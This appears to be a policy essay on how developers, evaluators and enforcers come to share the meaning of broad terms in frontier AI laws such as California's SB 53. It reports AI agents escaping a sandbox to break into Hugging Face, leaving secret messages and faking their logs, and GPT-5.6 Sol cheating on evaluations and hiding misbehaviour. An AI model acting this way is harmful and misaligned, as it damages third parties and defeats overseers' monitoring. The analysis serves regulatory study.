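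In *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory*, Arnold and Llerena (2026) asked whether state law required OpenAI to report a security incident. California, New York and Illinois define a "critical safety incident" identically, so in principle one analysis covers all three, although only California's law was in force. Three of the four kinds of incident in the definition require actual harm, such as bodily injury. Nobody was hurt, so only the fourth kind could apply, and it requires three elements.

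| What the clause requires | Why the intrusion might qualify | Why it might not |
|---|---|---|
| The model used deceptive techniques against its developer to subvert controls or monitoring | The agents got around their restrictions and tried to pass the test with stolen answers | They may just have used every means available, and in July the public did not know whether they had hidden anything |
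| This happened outside an evaluation "designed to elicit this behavior" | OpenAI designed the test to measure hacking on a set task, not to provoke an attack on a real company | The models were taking a hacking test at the time |
| It "demonstrates materially increased catastrophic risk" | Autonomous hacking makes an agent's actions potentially more harmful | So do most improvements in AI, and this intrusion was far removed from mass injury or enormous damage |

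Arnold and Llerena consider the last element the hardest to satisfy and call the overall answer "far from clear". They also point out that a developer may need to investigate before it can tell whether a model deceived it or catastrophic risk has risen, even though incident reports are meant to produce that kind of information.

KQED's *How OpenAI's Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law* was much more definite. It said the law covers only incidents that kill or injure someone or cause catastrophic harm, and that the law "expressly excludes" the kind of evaluation OpenAI was running. The article leaves out the law's category for deceptive models, which does not require an injury. It also treats the exclusion as covering the whole test, whereas Arnold and Llerena think it arguably covers only the behaviour the test was meant to provoke.

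California gave its official reading on August 10, when Jonathan Snow of the Governor's Office of Emergency Services told a legislative hearing that the intrusion "did not meet the threshold" for a report. Mission Local, a San Francisco news site, reports this conclusion without analysis of the clause behind it. A spokesperson for the office later told the site that the law "is not intended to make every cybersecurity incident involving an AI company reportable". That is true, but it does not explain why this intrusion was not reportable.

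New evidence came out after the hearing, when METR and Redwood Research, another research nonprofit, published an investigation in late August. According to Mission Local, the agents had left secret messages for each other and faked parts of their own activity logs. The fake logs make the case for deception considerably stronger than it looked in July. They are weaker evidence that catastrophic risk had materially increased, so an official could accept the new evidence and still give the same answer.

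OpenAI has not needed to defend a detailed reading of SB 53 in public. In August it asked California to strengthen the law. According to Fortune, this was a month after OpenAI learned of the intrusion. The request fits the view that the existing law did not cover the incident, though a company can want a stronger law without having decided what the current one means. The Next Web's *OpenAI wants California to toughen the AI law it once fought* cites a Politico report that the incident fell outside both the disclosure and the enforcement rules.

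Most of these readers reached or leaned towards the same verdict, but for different reasons. Suppose next year a model doing routine programming breaks into another company and alters its logs to hide what it did. KQED's point about evaluations would not apply, because no evaluation is under way. Arnold and Llerena's main doubt would remain, since a developer could still argue that the episode does not demonstrate a material increase in catastrophic risk. Nobody can tell from Snow's reported statement how his office would decide.

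### Who told whom

The public learned about the intrusion from the companies. Hugging Face disclosed on July 16 that an autonomous agent had attacked it, and OpenAI announced on July 21 that its own models were responsible. KQED reports that an OpenAI spokesperson told Bloomberg the company had communicated with law enforcement and other government authorities. That could mean OpenAI gave a full account to the right agency or only a brief notice.

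OpenAI limited the outside investigators to 18 days of activity, from June 26 to July 13, although it had detected irregular behaviour in May. At OpenAI's request, they also agreed not to investigate how effective its safeguards were or how well it had responded. The investigation could therefore establish a good deal about what the agents did, but it could not show whether evaluators and the developer agree on what counts as "adequate" safeguards.

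The European wording might have given a clearer answer than the American definition. The AI Act requires providers to report "serious incidents", and the Code of Practice gives signatories five days to report a serious cybersecurity breach involving their model, even if no one is injured. A cyberattack on another company fits that description fairly well. The developer's lawyer could still dispute whether the breach was "serious", or whether the duty covers a model not yet released.

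### Identical words, unsettled meaning

A month before the intrusion, Khan (2026) warned about this kind of dispute in *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI*. Writing for the Institute for Security and Technology, a policy research organisation, she annotated OpenAI's proposal for a federal law line by line. The proposal never defined "severe risk", although its rules on evaluations, whistleblowers and liability relied on the term. The term "critical safety incident" reminded her of a 2022 federal law on reporting cyberattacks against critical infrastructure. Four years after Congress passed that law, the incidents that companies must report still had no settled definition.

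She was criticizing OpenAI's proposal, and her criticism applies less well to the state laws, which do define a critical safety incident. She also says that the existing building blocks, from voluntary commitments to state laws and the European Code, do not share definitions. That is fair overall but too harsh on the three states, which copied one another's wording.

The argument over Hugging Face nevertheless supports her broader point. OpenAI's proposal described the three state laws as evidence of a "meaningful consensus". The legislatures had agreed on a text, but when the first prominent incident tested it, the answer was unclear under one reading and obvious under another, and officials gave their verdict with little public explanation.

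### What the enforcers have decided

Snow's statement concerned one phrase and one event, and a judge, not his office, makes the final decision. The office's web page, Cal OES's *California Cybersecurity Integration Center*, quotes the statutory duty to send summaries of catastrophic-risk assessments every three months and refers readers to the bill for more information. The quotation does not show developers how the office would decide a borderline case.

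Attorney General Rob Bonta has announced an investigation into the intrusion, which could produce a second official interpretation of the same facts. But he might decide the matter on other grounds, such as whether OpenAI followed its own framework, without interpreting the definition. At the August hearing, Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, who chairs the Assembly's privacy committee, said it was "unclear to date if anyone is actually complying with SB 53", Mission Local reported.

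The New York and Illinois laws were not yet in force in December 2026, so authorities there could not have found any breaches. Officials in either state could later interpret the shared definition differently from officials in California, since one state's interpretation does not bind another. The European Commission had been able to fine providers for only four months, which left little time for the Court of Justice to review a case.

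Agreement with enforcers cannot yet be measured, because that would take a series of decisions on comparable cases, preferably with reasons, and California has issued only one brief verdict. Developers and evaluators who say they know what an enforcer would call "material" or "adequate" are making predictions they have almost no way to check.

### How researchers could measure agreement

Researchers could adapt the design of the inspection studies to measure agreement before any lawsuit. They could write 24 short files on imaginary models, each containing test results, safeguards and an extract from the developer's framework. Some files would also describe an incident. The researchers would recruit perhaps a dozen people each from developers' safety teams, outside evaluators, and lawyers or officials who work on enforcement. Each person would decide alone whether the risk is "material", whether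 the mitigations are "adequate" and whether any incident is reportable.

Each file should state the probability of harm, to keep factual disputes out of the results. Most of the cases should be borderline, as in the Dutch study. Some should come in pairs that differ in a single fact, such as whether a model was taking a hacking test when it escaped. If the lawyers change their verdict between the two cases and the engineers do not, the two groups read an element differently.

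The participants should also predict the enforcers' majority verdict on each incident. Suppose the enforcers call 14 of 24 incidents reportable. A developer who knew only that most were reportable could answer "yes" every time and be right in 14 cases. If developers are right in 17 cases on average, they improve on that strategy by 3 cases out of a possible 10, a score of 30%. A score near zero would mean that developers had no useful idea of how enforcers treat individual cases.

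Afterwards, the groups could discuss their answers and then judge a new set of files, as the Dutch inspectors did. For a proper test, researchers would randomly assign only some participants to the discussion.

Two easier steps could come first. The Future of Life Institute could release each expert's grades without names, which would show how far seven well-informed people agree. A second team could rescore a sample of SaferAI's 780 judgements using the same frameworks and checklist, without looking at the published scores.

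Neither step would involve enforcers, and the larger study would depend on finding enough of them. Few officials work on these laws, and those who do may not want to reveal how they would decide a case they might later have to bring. Researchers could recruit retired judges and former prosecutors instead, but the study would then measure agreement with people who no longer have the power to find a breach.

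## Sharing a meaning while the science is unsettled

Developers, evaluators and enforcers would struggle to agree on what is "adequate" even if they all wanted to, because nobody can yet measure the dangers of frontier AI well. A leading argument for principles-based regulation starts from this inability to measure them.

### Principles first, rules later

Schuett, Anderljung and colleagues (2024), in *From Principles to Rules*, recommend that policymakers start with three steps:

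1. Require developers to follow high-level principles, such as reducing risks "to an acceptable level". Some requirements can be specific rules from the start.
2. Ensure that regulators and third parties closely oversee how developers comply.
3. Urgently build up regulators' capacity.

They expect the regime to become more rule-based as good practices emerge and regulators learn more. Their advice rests on seven assumptions:

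- A. People understand the risks of frontier AI poorly, and those risks are changing rapidly.
- B. Many safety practices are still new.
- C. Developers are best placed to improve those practices.
- D. Developers' incentives do not match the public interest.
- E. Regulators have limited expertise and limited access to information.
- F. Regulators are better placed to judge whether a company's practices are adequate than to write detailed rules.
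- G. Developers can handle regulatory uncertainty.

Anyone who rejects one or more of these assumptions, they say, might reasonably prefer more rules.

Assumptions A and B are good reasons not to write detailed rules yet. A law that prescribed today's tests might do little to reduce the risks while holding back useful models. But they also make a principle harder to interpret, because people learn what a broad word means from standard cases. Australian inspectors had seen many homes that were "homelike" and many that were not, but nobody has seen a set of safeguards succeed or fail against a pathogen that an AI model helped to make.

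Much therefore depends on Assumption F. Judging something is often easier than making it. A diner can tell that a soup is too salty without knowing how to cook, but the diner can taste the soup, and the effect of a safeguard is harder to observe. If ten years pass without an incident after a developer adopts biological safeguards, the safeguards may have worked, or nobody may have tried to get past them. Schuett and colleagues suggest that regulators consult independent experts where they lack expertise themselves, but this helps only if the experts agree on how much evidence is enough.

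The argument given for assumption G is that the few frontier developers have millions of customers and are worth billions of dollars. This shows that a developer could survive a wrong guess about what a principle means, but not that its guess is any more likely to be right.

Their second recommendation, oversight, does more to resolve the problem. Regulators might even work permanently in developers' offices, which would give both sides a steady supply of real cases to discuss. A legislature that adopts broad wording without this kind of oversight follows only part of their advice.

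### Three scores for one model

The evaluation of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol shows how unsettled measurement can also unsettle a word's meaning. METR tests models on more than 100 coding tasks and estimates a "50% time horizon". eWeek's *METR Test Finds OpenAI GPT-5.6 Sol’s Long-Task Score Hinges on Scoring Rules* (2026) explains that this is the time a human would need for tasks the model completes half the time. It does not measure how long the model can keep running.

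GPT-5.6 Sol cheated more often than any public model METR had evaluated with the same software. In one task, it extracted hidden source code that gave the expected answer. In others, it used its intermediate submissions to discover what the hidden tests would check. In June 2026, METR (2026) published three estimates, each counting these attempts differently.

| How METR counted cheating | Estimated time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
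|---|---|---|
| As failure, its usual practice | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Not at all | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| As success | Over 270 hours | None given |

The counting rule can greatly change a model's success rate. Suppose a model attempts 20 long tasks, solves four honestly, fails four honestly and cheats on 12. Its success rate is 20% if cheating counts as failure (4 of 20), 50% if the cheating attempts are excluded (4 of 8), and 80% if cheating counts as success (16 of 20).

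The right rule depends on what the number is for. A company that wants working software should count a stolen answer as a failure. Someone who worries that a model could get around its developer's controls might count the same answer as a sign of skill. Two evaluators would therefore need to agree on what "complete" means before they could compare their numbers.

Suppose a developer's framework required stronger safeguards for any model with a horizon above 40 hours. GPT-5.6 Sol would fall below the threshold on METR's usual count and above it on the other two. Even on the usual count, the confidence interval reaches 40 hours.

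METR did not consider any of the three estimates robust. It relied instead on other test scores that OpenAI had shared and on the long-term trend, which suggested that the model was not far ahead of its rivals. It concluded that the model would not fully automate AI research and did not meet OpenAI's "Critical" threshold for self-improvement. That seems reasonable, but someone else could give the trend less weight and reach a different conclusion.

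Khan sees a similar problem in OpenAI's proposal for a federal law, which relies on tracking loss of control and "recursive self-improvement", meaning AI that speeds up the development of AI. She points out that nobody has agreed on how to measure either, and argues that a duty to monitor something the field cannot define binds no one. This goes slightly too far, because a law could require developers to report each time a model disables its monitoring, even if nobody can measure loss of control. But if the law required developers to keep the risk of losing control "low", lawmakers could not expect them all to interpret that the same way.

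### Where specialists differ

The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, a review of the evidence chaired by Yoshua Bengio with contributions from more than 100 experts, describes an "evaluation gap" in which a model's test results before release do not reliably predict how useful or dangerous it will be in the world. Experts disagree especially about loss of control. Some consider it implausible, while others think it could end in human extinction. They differ about what future models will be able to do, how those models will tend to behave, and where people will use them.

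The size of the disagreement depends heavily on the question. In 2023 the Forecasting Research Institute brought together 22 forecasters and specialists who disagreed about the danger of AI. The concerned group put the chance that AI would cause an existential catastrophe by 2100 at 20%, more than 160 times the sceptical group's estimate of 0.12%.

Forecasters' estimates are much closer for smaller disasters. Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* describes a survey from May and June 2026 in which the median expert gave a 62% chance that an AI-driven event would kill at least 50 people or cause $100 billion in damage by the end of 2050. The median "superforecaster", someone with an excellent record of prediction, gave 70%. These were different people answering a different question, and a median doesn't show how much individuals disagree. Still, the threshold for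 deaths is almost the same as in SB 53, so specialists may disagree less about the harms the American laws cover than their arguments about extinction suggest.

A developer still cannot tell from this whether its own risk is "material". If the chance is the same every year, 62% by the end of 2050 works out at about 4% a year for all the AI in the world, but the statute concerns one developer's models and only certain kinds of incident. Specialists could agree on the 4% and still disagree about how much of it to assign to a particular company.

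Saeri, Graham and colleagues (2026), in *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, asked 272 experts about 24 risks. Over three rounds, the experts saw one another's reasons and could revise their answers. On average, they gave a 21.5% chance that dangerous AI capabilities would cause a catastrophe by 2030 if governments and companies carried on as they were. The 95% confidence interval for this average was 16.9% to 26.4%, which does not measure how much individual experts disagreed. A catastrophe meant, for example, more than a million deaths or more than $100 billion in losses, which are far higher thresholds than those in SB 53.

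The experts also rated how vulnerable various groups were to each risk on a five-point scale. Saeri and colleagues counted a rating as a consensus if 90% of the experts were within one point of the median. The experts reached consensus on 81% of the ratings with a median of "extremely vulnerable", but on only 14% of those with a median of "moderately vulnerable". There is less room to disagree at the top of a scale, which may explain part of the gap. But disputes about whether safeguards are adequate will mostly concern cases in the middle of the scale.

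The survey asked experts to estimate each risk again, assuming that governments and companies made "pragmatic and cost-effective efforts" to reduce it. Saeri and colleagues deliberately kept this description short, and acknowledge that different experts may have imagined different policies. The average estimated chance of catastrophe from dangerous capabilities fell to 12%, but that average may combine estimates based on different assumptions about policy.

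*The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) found that about half of the variation in experts' forecasts about AI came from disagreement between experts, and the other half from each expert's own uncertainty. So even if discussion brought all the experts to the same view, they would still consider a wide range of outcomes possible.

Some of the disagreement may come from differences in training. *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (2025) reports that the AI experts who knew least about the main ideas in AI safety were also the least worried about catastrophe. If unfamiliarity causes the lack of concern, a course like the one for Australian nursing directors might narrow the disagreement. But people who already worry about AI are more likely to read about its dangers, and the survey cannot easily separate the two explanations.

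### Agreeing on a method

Jurors in a criminal trial can reach the same verdict even though they may differ about how likely it is that the defendant is guilty, because they all know that the prosecution must prove its case and that a reasonable doubt means acquittal. The people who interpret "adequate safeguards" could similarly agree on who has to prove what, which evidence counts and what to do when in doubt.

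Developers already do this to some extent. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, several companies added safeguards to new models in 2025 because their tests could not rule out that the models would help novices develop biological weapons. OpenAI later gave a similar reason for treating GPT-5.3-Codex as High in cybersecurity. Suppose one specialist thinks there is a 30% chance that a model would give novices real help, and another thinks the chance is 5%. If both accept that the safeguards apply until tests rule out the danger, they will both require the safeguards when the tests don't rule it out.

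A duty that applies until the developer has ruled out a danger can have a shared meaning before the science is settled. It also gives developers a reason to do the science, because good tests are the only way to escape the duty. *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance* (Ball and Ramakrishnan 2025) warns that a law covering only models with known dangerous properties would have the opposite effect, encouraging developers not to look for those properties.

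But "rule out" is another broad phrase. If the two specialists ignore any chance below 10%, one will drop the safeguards and the other will keep them, so their different estimates matter again. A shared method therefore has to specify how much doubt is too much, which depends partly on values.

Developers and evaluators also apply the cautious method inconsistently. OpenAI used it for GPT-5.3-Codex's hacking ability but not for its autonomy. METR lacked a robust measurement of GPT-5.6 Sol and still did not treat it as Critical. METR had some positive evidence for its conclusion, but a reader who required a reliable test before ruling anything out would have classified the model differently.

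The method could also become useless if tests get worse. Models increasingly detect when they are being tested, so a developer may eventually be unable to rule out any dangerous capability. Every new model would then get the same classification. Everyone would agree on it, but it would no longer distinguish more dangerous models from less dangerous ones.

There is some agreement on what researchers should study. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026), an international research agenda, begins with risk assessment and includes a section on assessing the risk of losing control. This is only a modest sign of a shared method, because people can agree that a question is important while expecting very different answers.

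### Cases that go out of date

People usually learn to apply a method by discussing cases, and cases about frontier AI become outdated quickly. METR estimated a time horizon of 2 hours and 42 minutes for GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, an OpenAI model from late 2025. About seven months later, the lowest estimate for GPT-5.6 Sol was more than four times as long. Both estimates are rough, and their ranges slightly overlap. If evaluators had agreed that a certain kind of monitoring was adequate for the earlier model, they would have to start the discussion again for a model that can do jobs lasting longer than a working day.

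Courts would be further behind. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* estimates that these horizons have doubled every seven months on average since 2019. At that rate, a ruling two years after a model's release would concern a model with about one eleventh the horizon of those current at the time of the ruling.

The kinds of behaviour people have to judge also change. In February 2026 the same review described models that had disabled simulated monitoring in laboratory experiments, and reported that such attempts typically failed in basic ways or were detected. By the end of August, the public knew that OpenAI's agents had broken into a real company and faked some of their own activity logs. An evaluator who had learned from the laboratory examples would have had no similar case to consult.

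Some cases should stay useful longer, especially those about evidence. In reviewing one of Anthropic's risk reports, METR objected that the company had counted a missing survey answer as a "no". That would be a mistake regardless of how capable the model was. A community that collected such decisions could keep applying them to new generations of models.

Even judgements about evidence can go out of date. METR found it reassuring that OpenAI had detected GPT-5.6 Sol cheating and hiding its misbehaviour, because this suggested that the company would also notice something worse. But METR says it could become more worried if future models misbehaved much less, since they might have learned to avoid detection. An evaluator trained to treat a clean record as reassuring would have to learn when to distrust it.

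### Fixed limits in the meantime

If people cannot yet agree on what broad words require, a legislature could set limits that need less interpretation. Schuett and colleagues note that the law could specify which training procedures are allowed, ban models with particular capabilities, or cap the computing power that developers use for training. They recommend starting with principles for AI and moving to rules later, but they point out that American nuclear regulation largely began with concrete rules written by in-house experts, which regulators later modified in light of a more principles-based approach.

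The case for fixed limits is stronger than it first appears, because a principle still requires someone to judge how dangerous a model is. It leaves that judgment to each developer, which has a commercial interest in a lenient answer. A legislature that picks a number makes one public guess, which critics can challenge. The same limit also applies to a developer's rivals, so a careful company need not worry that they are interpreting the law more generously. Fixed limits also reduce the need to wait for courts to supply the law's meaning, which is consistent with Kaplow's argument.

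The main objection is that choosing the limit requires the same missing knowledge. Ball and Ramakrishnan illustrate this with the threshold of 10²⁶ operations, which California's failed SB 1047 used and SB 53 later adopted. They say no research had found that models above this threshold were especially likely to cause a catastrophe. The threshold was a rough way to capture the next generation of models. In September 2024, OpenAI released o1-mini, a small model that used extra computing power to reason before it answered. It outperformed many frontier models in mathematics and coding, but its training almost certainly used fewer than 10²⁶ operations.

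Counting the operations also requires interpretation. Ball and Ramakrishnan ask whether a developer should include training runs that failed, or the computing power it used to generate artificial training data. Two states with the same threshold could answer differently, so a model could be covered in one state but not the other.

This objection works well against limits on how capable a model may be. A ban on models with a time horizon above 40 hours would reopen the argument about cheating. A legislature could respond by choosing a deliberately strict limit. Suppose specialists think models are equally likely to become too dangerous at a horizon of 20, 40 or 80 hours. A 20-hour limit would never be too lax, but it would have a two-thirds chance of holding back some safe models. Choosing it would mean deciding which mistake is worse, and a legislature can do that without settling the science.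 But if the dangerous point could be anywhere from two hours to 2,000, the same strategy would ban models that companies already sell.

The objection is much weaker against limits on procedure. A legislature can require 30 days of outside testing before release, or require developers to keep their agents' activity logs for five years, without knowing how dangerous a model is. It can also use a fixed number to decide whom the law covers. Ball and Ramakrishnan suggest covering companies that spend more than, for example, $1 billion a year on AI research and development. That figure does not have to reflect the danger of any particular model, because its purpose is to identify the few companies that regulators should watch.

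### Making disagreement smaller

Ball and Ramakrishnan call reducing uncertainty and disagreement about the risks "arguably the chief task, at least for now" of a law on frontier AI. On this view, a legislature's first law should make developers reveal what lawmakers and the public would need to know to decide later how much danger is acceptable.

For example, a developer might have to disclose at regular intervals whether it had found major new capabilities or dangerous tendencies in its models, and how it had tested for them. Between these disclosures, it might also have to report any decision likely to increase capabilities substantially. Ball and Ramakrishnan leave open whether the law should demand more than this, partly because they may disagree with each other.

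These duties still contain broad words, such as "major" and "substantially", but a mistake about them is easier to correct than a mistake about "adequate". If a developer fails to report a capability that the regulator considers major, the regulator can ask for the test results and tell every developer to report similar findings in future. But people may die before anyone can correct a developer's mistaken judgment that its safeguards are adequate.

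Disclosure could reduce both halves of the variation that Murphy and colleagues found. Specialists who disagree because only some have seen a company's internal tests could look at the same results, and better tests could make each specialist less uncertain. Disclosure would do less to reduce disagreement between people who weigh benefits against risks differently, or who differ on whether to judge a model by its total risk or by the risk it adds.

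Khan warns that if Congress overrides the state laws before federal officials have working evaluation methods, there will be a period when neither system functions. Developers might then stop filing some of the reports that specialists need to work out what the broad words should mean.

Disclosure would not stop a developer from releasing a model while people still disagreed about how dangerous it was. A legislature that wanted protection in the meantime would have to add duties that do not depend on how the disagreement is resolved, such as the fixed period of outside testing.

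## How shared readings form, and how they go wrong

Regulators in finance and safety have long used guidance, codes, published decisions and audits to help people agree on what broadly worded rules mean, and companies and governments have started to do the same for AI. Each method builds agreement among different people, and each can spread a mistaken interpretation as easily as a sound one.

### Official guidance

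A regulator can publish its own interpretation of a principle. This gives firms the same reading as the regulator even if they never talk to one another, but a court may still disagree with it. Black saw early signs that the tribunal hearing appeals against Britain's Financial Services Authority would expect the Authority to tell firms fairly precisely what a broad principle required.

The European Commission issued guidance of this kind in July 2025, when it explained which companies the AI Act's duties on general-purpose models cover. A company that modifies someone else's model takes on a provider's duties if the change is significant enough. The guidelines suggest checking whether the modification used more than a third of the computing power that trained the original. If the original took 3 × 10²⁵ operations, the threshold is 10²⁵. A company can apply this test without sharing the Commission's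 sense of what is "significant". But the guidelines offer no similar figure for an "acceptable" risk.

More guidance does not always produce more certainty. According to Black, when the Financial Services Authority published many speeches and papers on treating customers fairly, compliance officers and their lawyers pored over every speech for the slightest hint of a change. Even if each document was clear, firms could not be sure which one mattered most. An AI regulator could avoid much of this uncertainty by keeping its interpretations in one public document and updating it, instead of answering developers' questions one at a time.

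### Industry guidance and codes of practice

Firms can also write the guidance themselves. This aligns them with each other first, and with the regulator only if the regulator endorses the guidance. The Financial Services Authority cut its rules on money laundering to two pages and relied on guidance from an industry steering group. It also made different parts of the investment industry agree on the contested subject of soft commissions, which are services such as research that brokers give fund managers in return for their business.

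The Authority then began to "confirm" industry guidance officially. It described confirmed guidance as a "shield" but not a "sword". A firm that followed the guidance could cite it as a defence, though not an absolute one, and the Authority would not punish a firm merely for doing something else. This is sensible if the guidance is good, because it gives cautious firms some certainty without forcing every firm to do the same thing. If the guidance is weak, however, the regulator has promised to treat firms leniently for following it.

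In AI, the nearest equivalent to the industry steering group is the Frontier Model Forum, which Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI founded in 2023. It publishes reports on how its members test for dangerous capabilities and reduce risks. These reports can help engineers at rival companies use words in the same way, but following them does not protect a developer from a lawsuit. An early version of California's Senate Bill 813, proposed in 2025, would have given developers a defence in injury lawsuits if a private body approved by the Attorney General had certified them. That protection would have been much stronger than the British one, which concerned only enforcement by the regulator.

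The European Code of Practice brought more people into the drafting. Independent experts wrote it after taking comments from companies, academics and campaigners, and the Commission then endorsed it as an adequate way to show compliance. Developers that do not sign must show compliance another way. The Commission's AI Office also chairs a taskforce where signatories discuss how to apply the Code, which is probably the closest thing in AI to the repeated exchanges that Black recommends. But companies choose whether to take part. Meta refused to sign, and xAI signed only the safety and security chapter.

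Codes can also multiply. After the financial crisis, several bodies wrote principles on bankers' pay. Black (2010), in *The Rise, Fall and Fate of Principles Based Regulation*, recounts that the Financial Services Authority published a draft in February 2009, an international forum of regulators followed on April 2, and a committee of European bank supervisors on April 20. The European Commission issued recommendations a few days later. No two sets matched exactly, even though everyone was calling for international coordination. A frontier developer is in a similar position if it has to reconcile the European Code, three state laws, its industry's guidance and its own framework.

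### Joint testing and technical standards

When two organisations test the same model, they learn whether they measure things the same way. In November 2024 a network of government AI institutes ran its first joint test, on a model from Meta, and found that small differences in method could change the results. The following summer, OpenAI and Anthropic ran their own safety tests on each other's public models.

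Joint tests align evaluators' measurements much more than their judgements. In one of OpenAI's tests, Anthropic's models declined to answer up to 70% of questions when they were unsure, whereas some of OpenAI's models answered more often and made more factual errors. Both companies could accept these figures and still disagree about which behaviour is better. The Dutch nursing-home inspectors became more consistent after discussing how risky particular cases were. To get a similar benefit, institutes would have to compare verdicts as well as scores. For example, each could write down whether it considers a model's safeguards adequate before seeing the others' answers.

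Technical standards can turn a method that works into a routine that engineers and auditors in many countries follow, as car engineers have done for hazards caused by malfunctions. The main international standard for managing AI, ISO/IEC 42001, is much less specific about danger. It covers how an organisation manages its AI systems, including how it assigns responsibilities and assesses risks, so two auditors could agree that a developer meets the standard without agreeing that a given model is safe enough to release. Under the AI Act, developers can rely on the Code of Practice until there is a European standard for their duties. Committees take years to write a standard, which is a bigger problem for AI models than for car brakes because AI models change faster.

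### Published decisions

A published decision can align how everyone, including courts, reads a standard if it explains why the facts did or did not meet it. British firms had a growing number of such decisions before the financial crisis. Black reports that the proportion of the Financial Services Authority's enforcement actions that relied on principles alone rose from 30% in 2006–07 to 44% in 2007–08. A firm that wanted to know what "due care" meant could look at the actions taken against other firms.

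AI developers have almost nothing comparable to study, and they may not have much more for years. The number of decisions that are useful at any time is roughly

decisions per year × years for which each stays relevant.

Suppose a state's authorities decide one disputed case a year, and changes in the technology make each decision obsolete after two years. Developers would then have about two useful decisions to learn from, however long the law had been in force. A nursing-home inspector who inspects 50 homes a year, and whose experience stays relevant for 20 years, would eventually have about 1,000 cases to draw on.

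With so few developers, a regulator can more easily talk to them all, but there are also fewer disputes. Some disputes may end in settlements, which often do not explain how the law applies, and more cases could come only after more accidents.

Officials can provide more examples of how they interpret the rules without waiting for lawsuits. If they published their reasons for accepting or questioning the safeguards on 15 major models a year, and each opinion stayed useful for two years, developers would have 30 to consult. They could also rule on hypothetical cases, or explain why an incident was not reportable, as California's officials could have done after the Hugging Face intrusion. These opinions would carry less weight than court judgments, but developers would learn how officials reason.

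The European Code already gives past assessments some weight. A developer can often avoid an external evaluation if its new model is "similarly safe or safer" than one that has already been through the Code's full process. This saves work but makes later decisions depend on the quality of the earlier assessment.

### Independent auditors

An auditor who visits several companies can carry an interpretation from one to another, much as advisers did on London's junior stock market. The auditor also has to reach a verdict, while someone writing a general guideline does not. Illinois will require annual audits of large developers from 2028. If two or three firms do all the audits, they could agree fairly quickly on what "substantially complied" means. But if each developer hires a different auditor and the auditors never discuss their interpretations, there could be as many interpretations as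 developers.

California's Assembly Bill 1405, introduced in 2025, proposed a state register of AI auditors and a way for the public to report auditor misconduct. A register would help officials find auditors and train them together, but it would not by itself lead the auditors to agree on what makes a safeguard adequate.

Embedded evaluators, such as the METR team at Anthropic, work inside a company, so unlike annual auditors they can see how it applies its policies from day to day and raise objections before it makes a decision. This is probably the quickest way for an evaluator and a developer to come to understand each other, but enforcers will share that understanding only if the evaluators can tell them what they have learned.

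### How standards harden

All these methods tend to make a broad standard narrower in use. The legal philosopher Frederick Schauer calls this tendency "rulification" in *The Tyranny of Choice and the Rulification of Standards* (2005). As Black reports his view, regulators tend to "round off" the hard corners of rules and "sharpen" the soft edges of principles, so precise rules become looser in practice and principles become more rigid.

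Suppose an official has to decide whether developers' filters are adequate. She approves one that blocks 99% of harmful requests in a test and another that blocks 98%, and rejects one that blocks 94%. Her successor looks at the file and uses 98% as the pass mark, because that is quicker than thinking through each case and treats companies consistently. Developers hear about this and design their filters to score 98%. The law still requires "adequate" filters, but everyone involved now takes that to mean 98%, a threshold no one formally adopted.

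Developers may welcome this because they can predict the official's decision. But the public may be worse off if the score stops measuring what it used to, for example because attackers have learned to disguise their requests. Black notes that a regulator's specific interpretation can drift far from the published words, sometimes because officials made a policy decision without announcing it. An authority can reduce the problem by publishing its working rule, the reason for it and a review date. Then a developer can at least argue that the reason no longer applies.

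### When courts accepted employers' procedures

People can also agree on an interpretation that mainly suits the regulated firms. The Civil Rights Act of 1964 prohibited American employers from discriminating but left them considerable freedom in how to comply. Many employers created grievance procedures, formal evaluations and policies against harassment. Edelman, Krieger and colleagues argue in *When organizations rule* (2011) that these structures became symbols of compliance, first within companies and eventually in court. They call this process "legal endogeneity", meaning that the organisations a law regulates help to shape what judges think it requires.

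A company adopts a complaints procedure to show that it takes the law seriously. Other companies copy it, and personnel managers and lawyers begin to call it good practice. When an employee sues, the company points to the procedure. A judge who has seen the same procedure at many respectable companies may then treat its existence as evidence that the company did not discriminate, without asking whether anyone who used it got a fair hearing.

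Krieger, Best and Edelman (2015) tested this idea in *When “Best Practices” Win, Employees Lose*, using a representative sample of federal court opinions from the first 35 years after the Act. They found that employers were much more likely to win when judges relied uncritically on the presence of such structures. That reliance may not have caused every extra win, because judges may lean on an employer's procedures more readily when the employee's case is weak for other reasons. Written opinions also leave out the many disputes that settle and those that employees drop because they expect to lose.

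A court can be right to consider a company's procedures. A complaints office that investigates properly and disciplines managers is good evidence that an employer is trying to prevent harassment. But the staff handbook might look identical if the office just forwarded each complaint to the manager it concerned, which would be evidence of the opposite. Courts therefore make a mistake when they accept a procedure without checking how it works.

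Frontier AI law began closer to this outcome than employment law did. Employers invented their procedures after Congress had passed a general ban on discrimination, and the courts gradually accepted them. AI companies were already publishing safety frameworks when California passed SB 53, and the legislature built the law around them. The statute also refers to "industry-consensus best practices", so if developers all adopt a weak practice, a judge may take its popularity as a sign of quality. The legislature had some good reasons to rely on the frameworks, since they already existed and it knew of no better method. But a court that wants to question whether a framework is adequate will have less law to rely on than a court applying a ban on discrimination.

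### NASA and the O-rings

Experts can also slowly reach a bad agreement without anyone trying to weaken the standard. The sociologist Diane Vaughan describes such a case in *The Challenger Launch Decision* (1996). The space shuttle Challenger broke apart in January 1986, killing all seven people on board, after hot gas escaped through a joint in one of its booster rockets. Rubber O-rings were supposed to seal the joints, and the designers had not expected the gas to damage the rings.

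On the space shuttle's second flight, in 1981, gas eroded an O-ring by 0.053 inches. Engineers investigated. Tests later suggested that a ring could lose nearly twice as much and still seal, and the engineers concluded that the risk was acceptable. There was more damage on later flights. Each time, the engineers analysed the damage, found reasons to think the joint would still hold, and recommended flying. They came to expect damage that had surprised them in 1981. Vaughan calls this "the normalization of deviance".

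Much of her account describes how carefully people followed procedure. They documented the damage, reviewed it at several levels and formally accepted the risk. In 1985 NASA made the problem an official constraint on launching, then waived the constraint for each flight that followed. These waivers weakened the rule, but granting them did not feel like breaking it because waivers were a normal part of the system.

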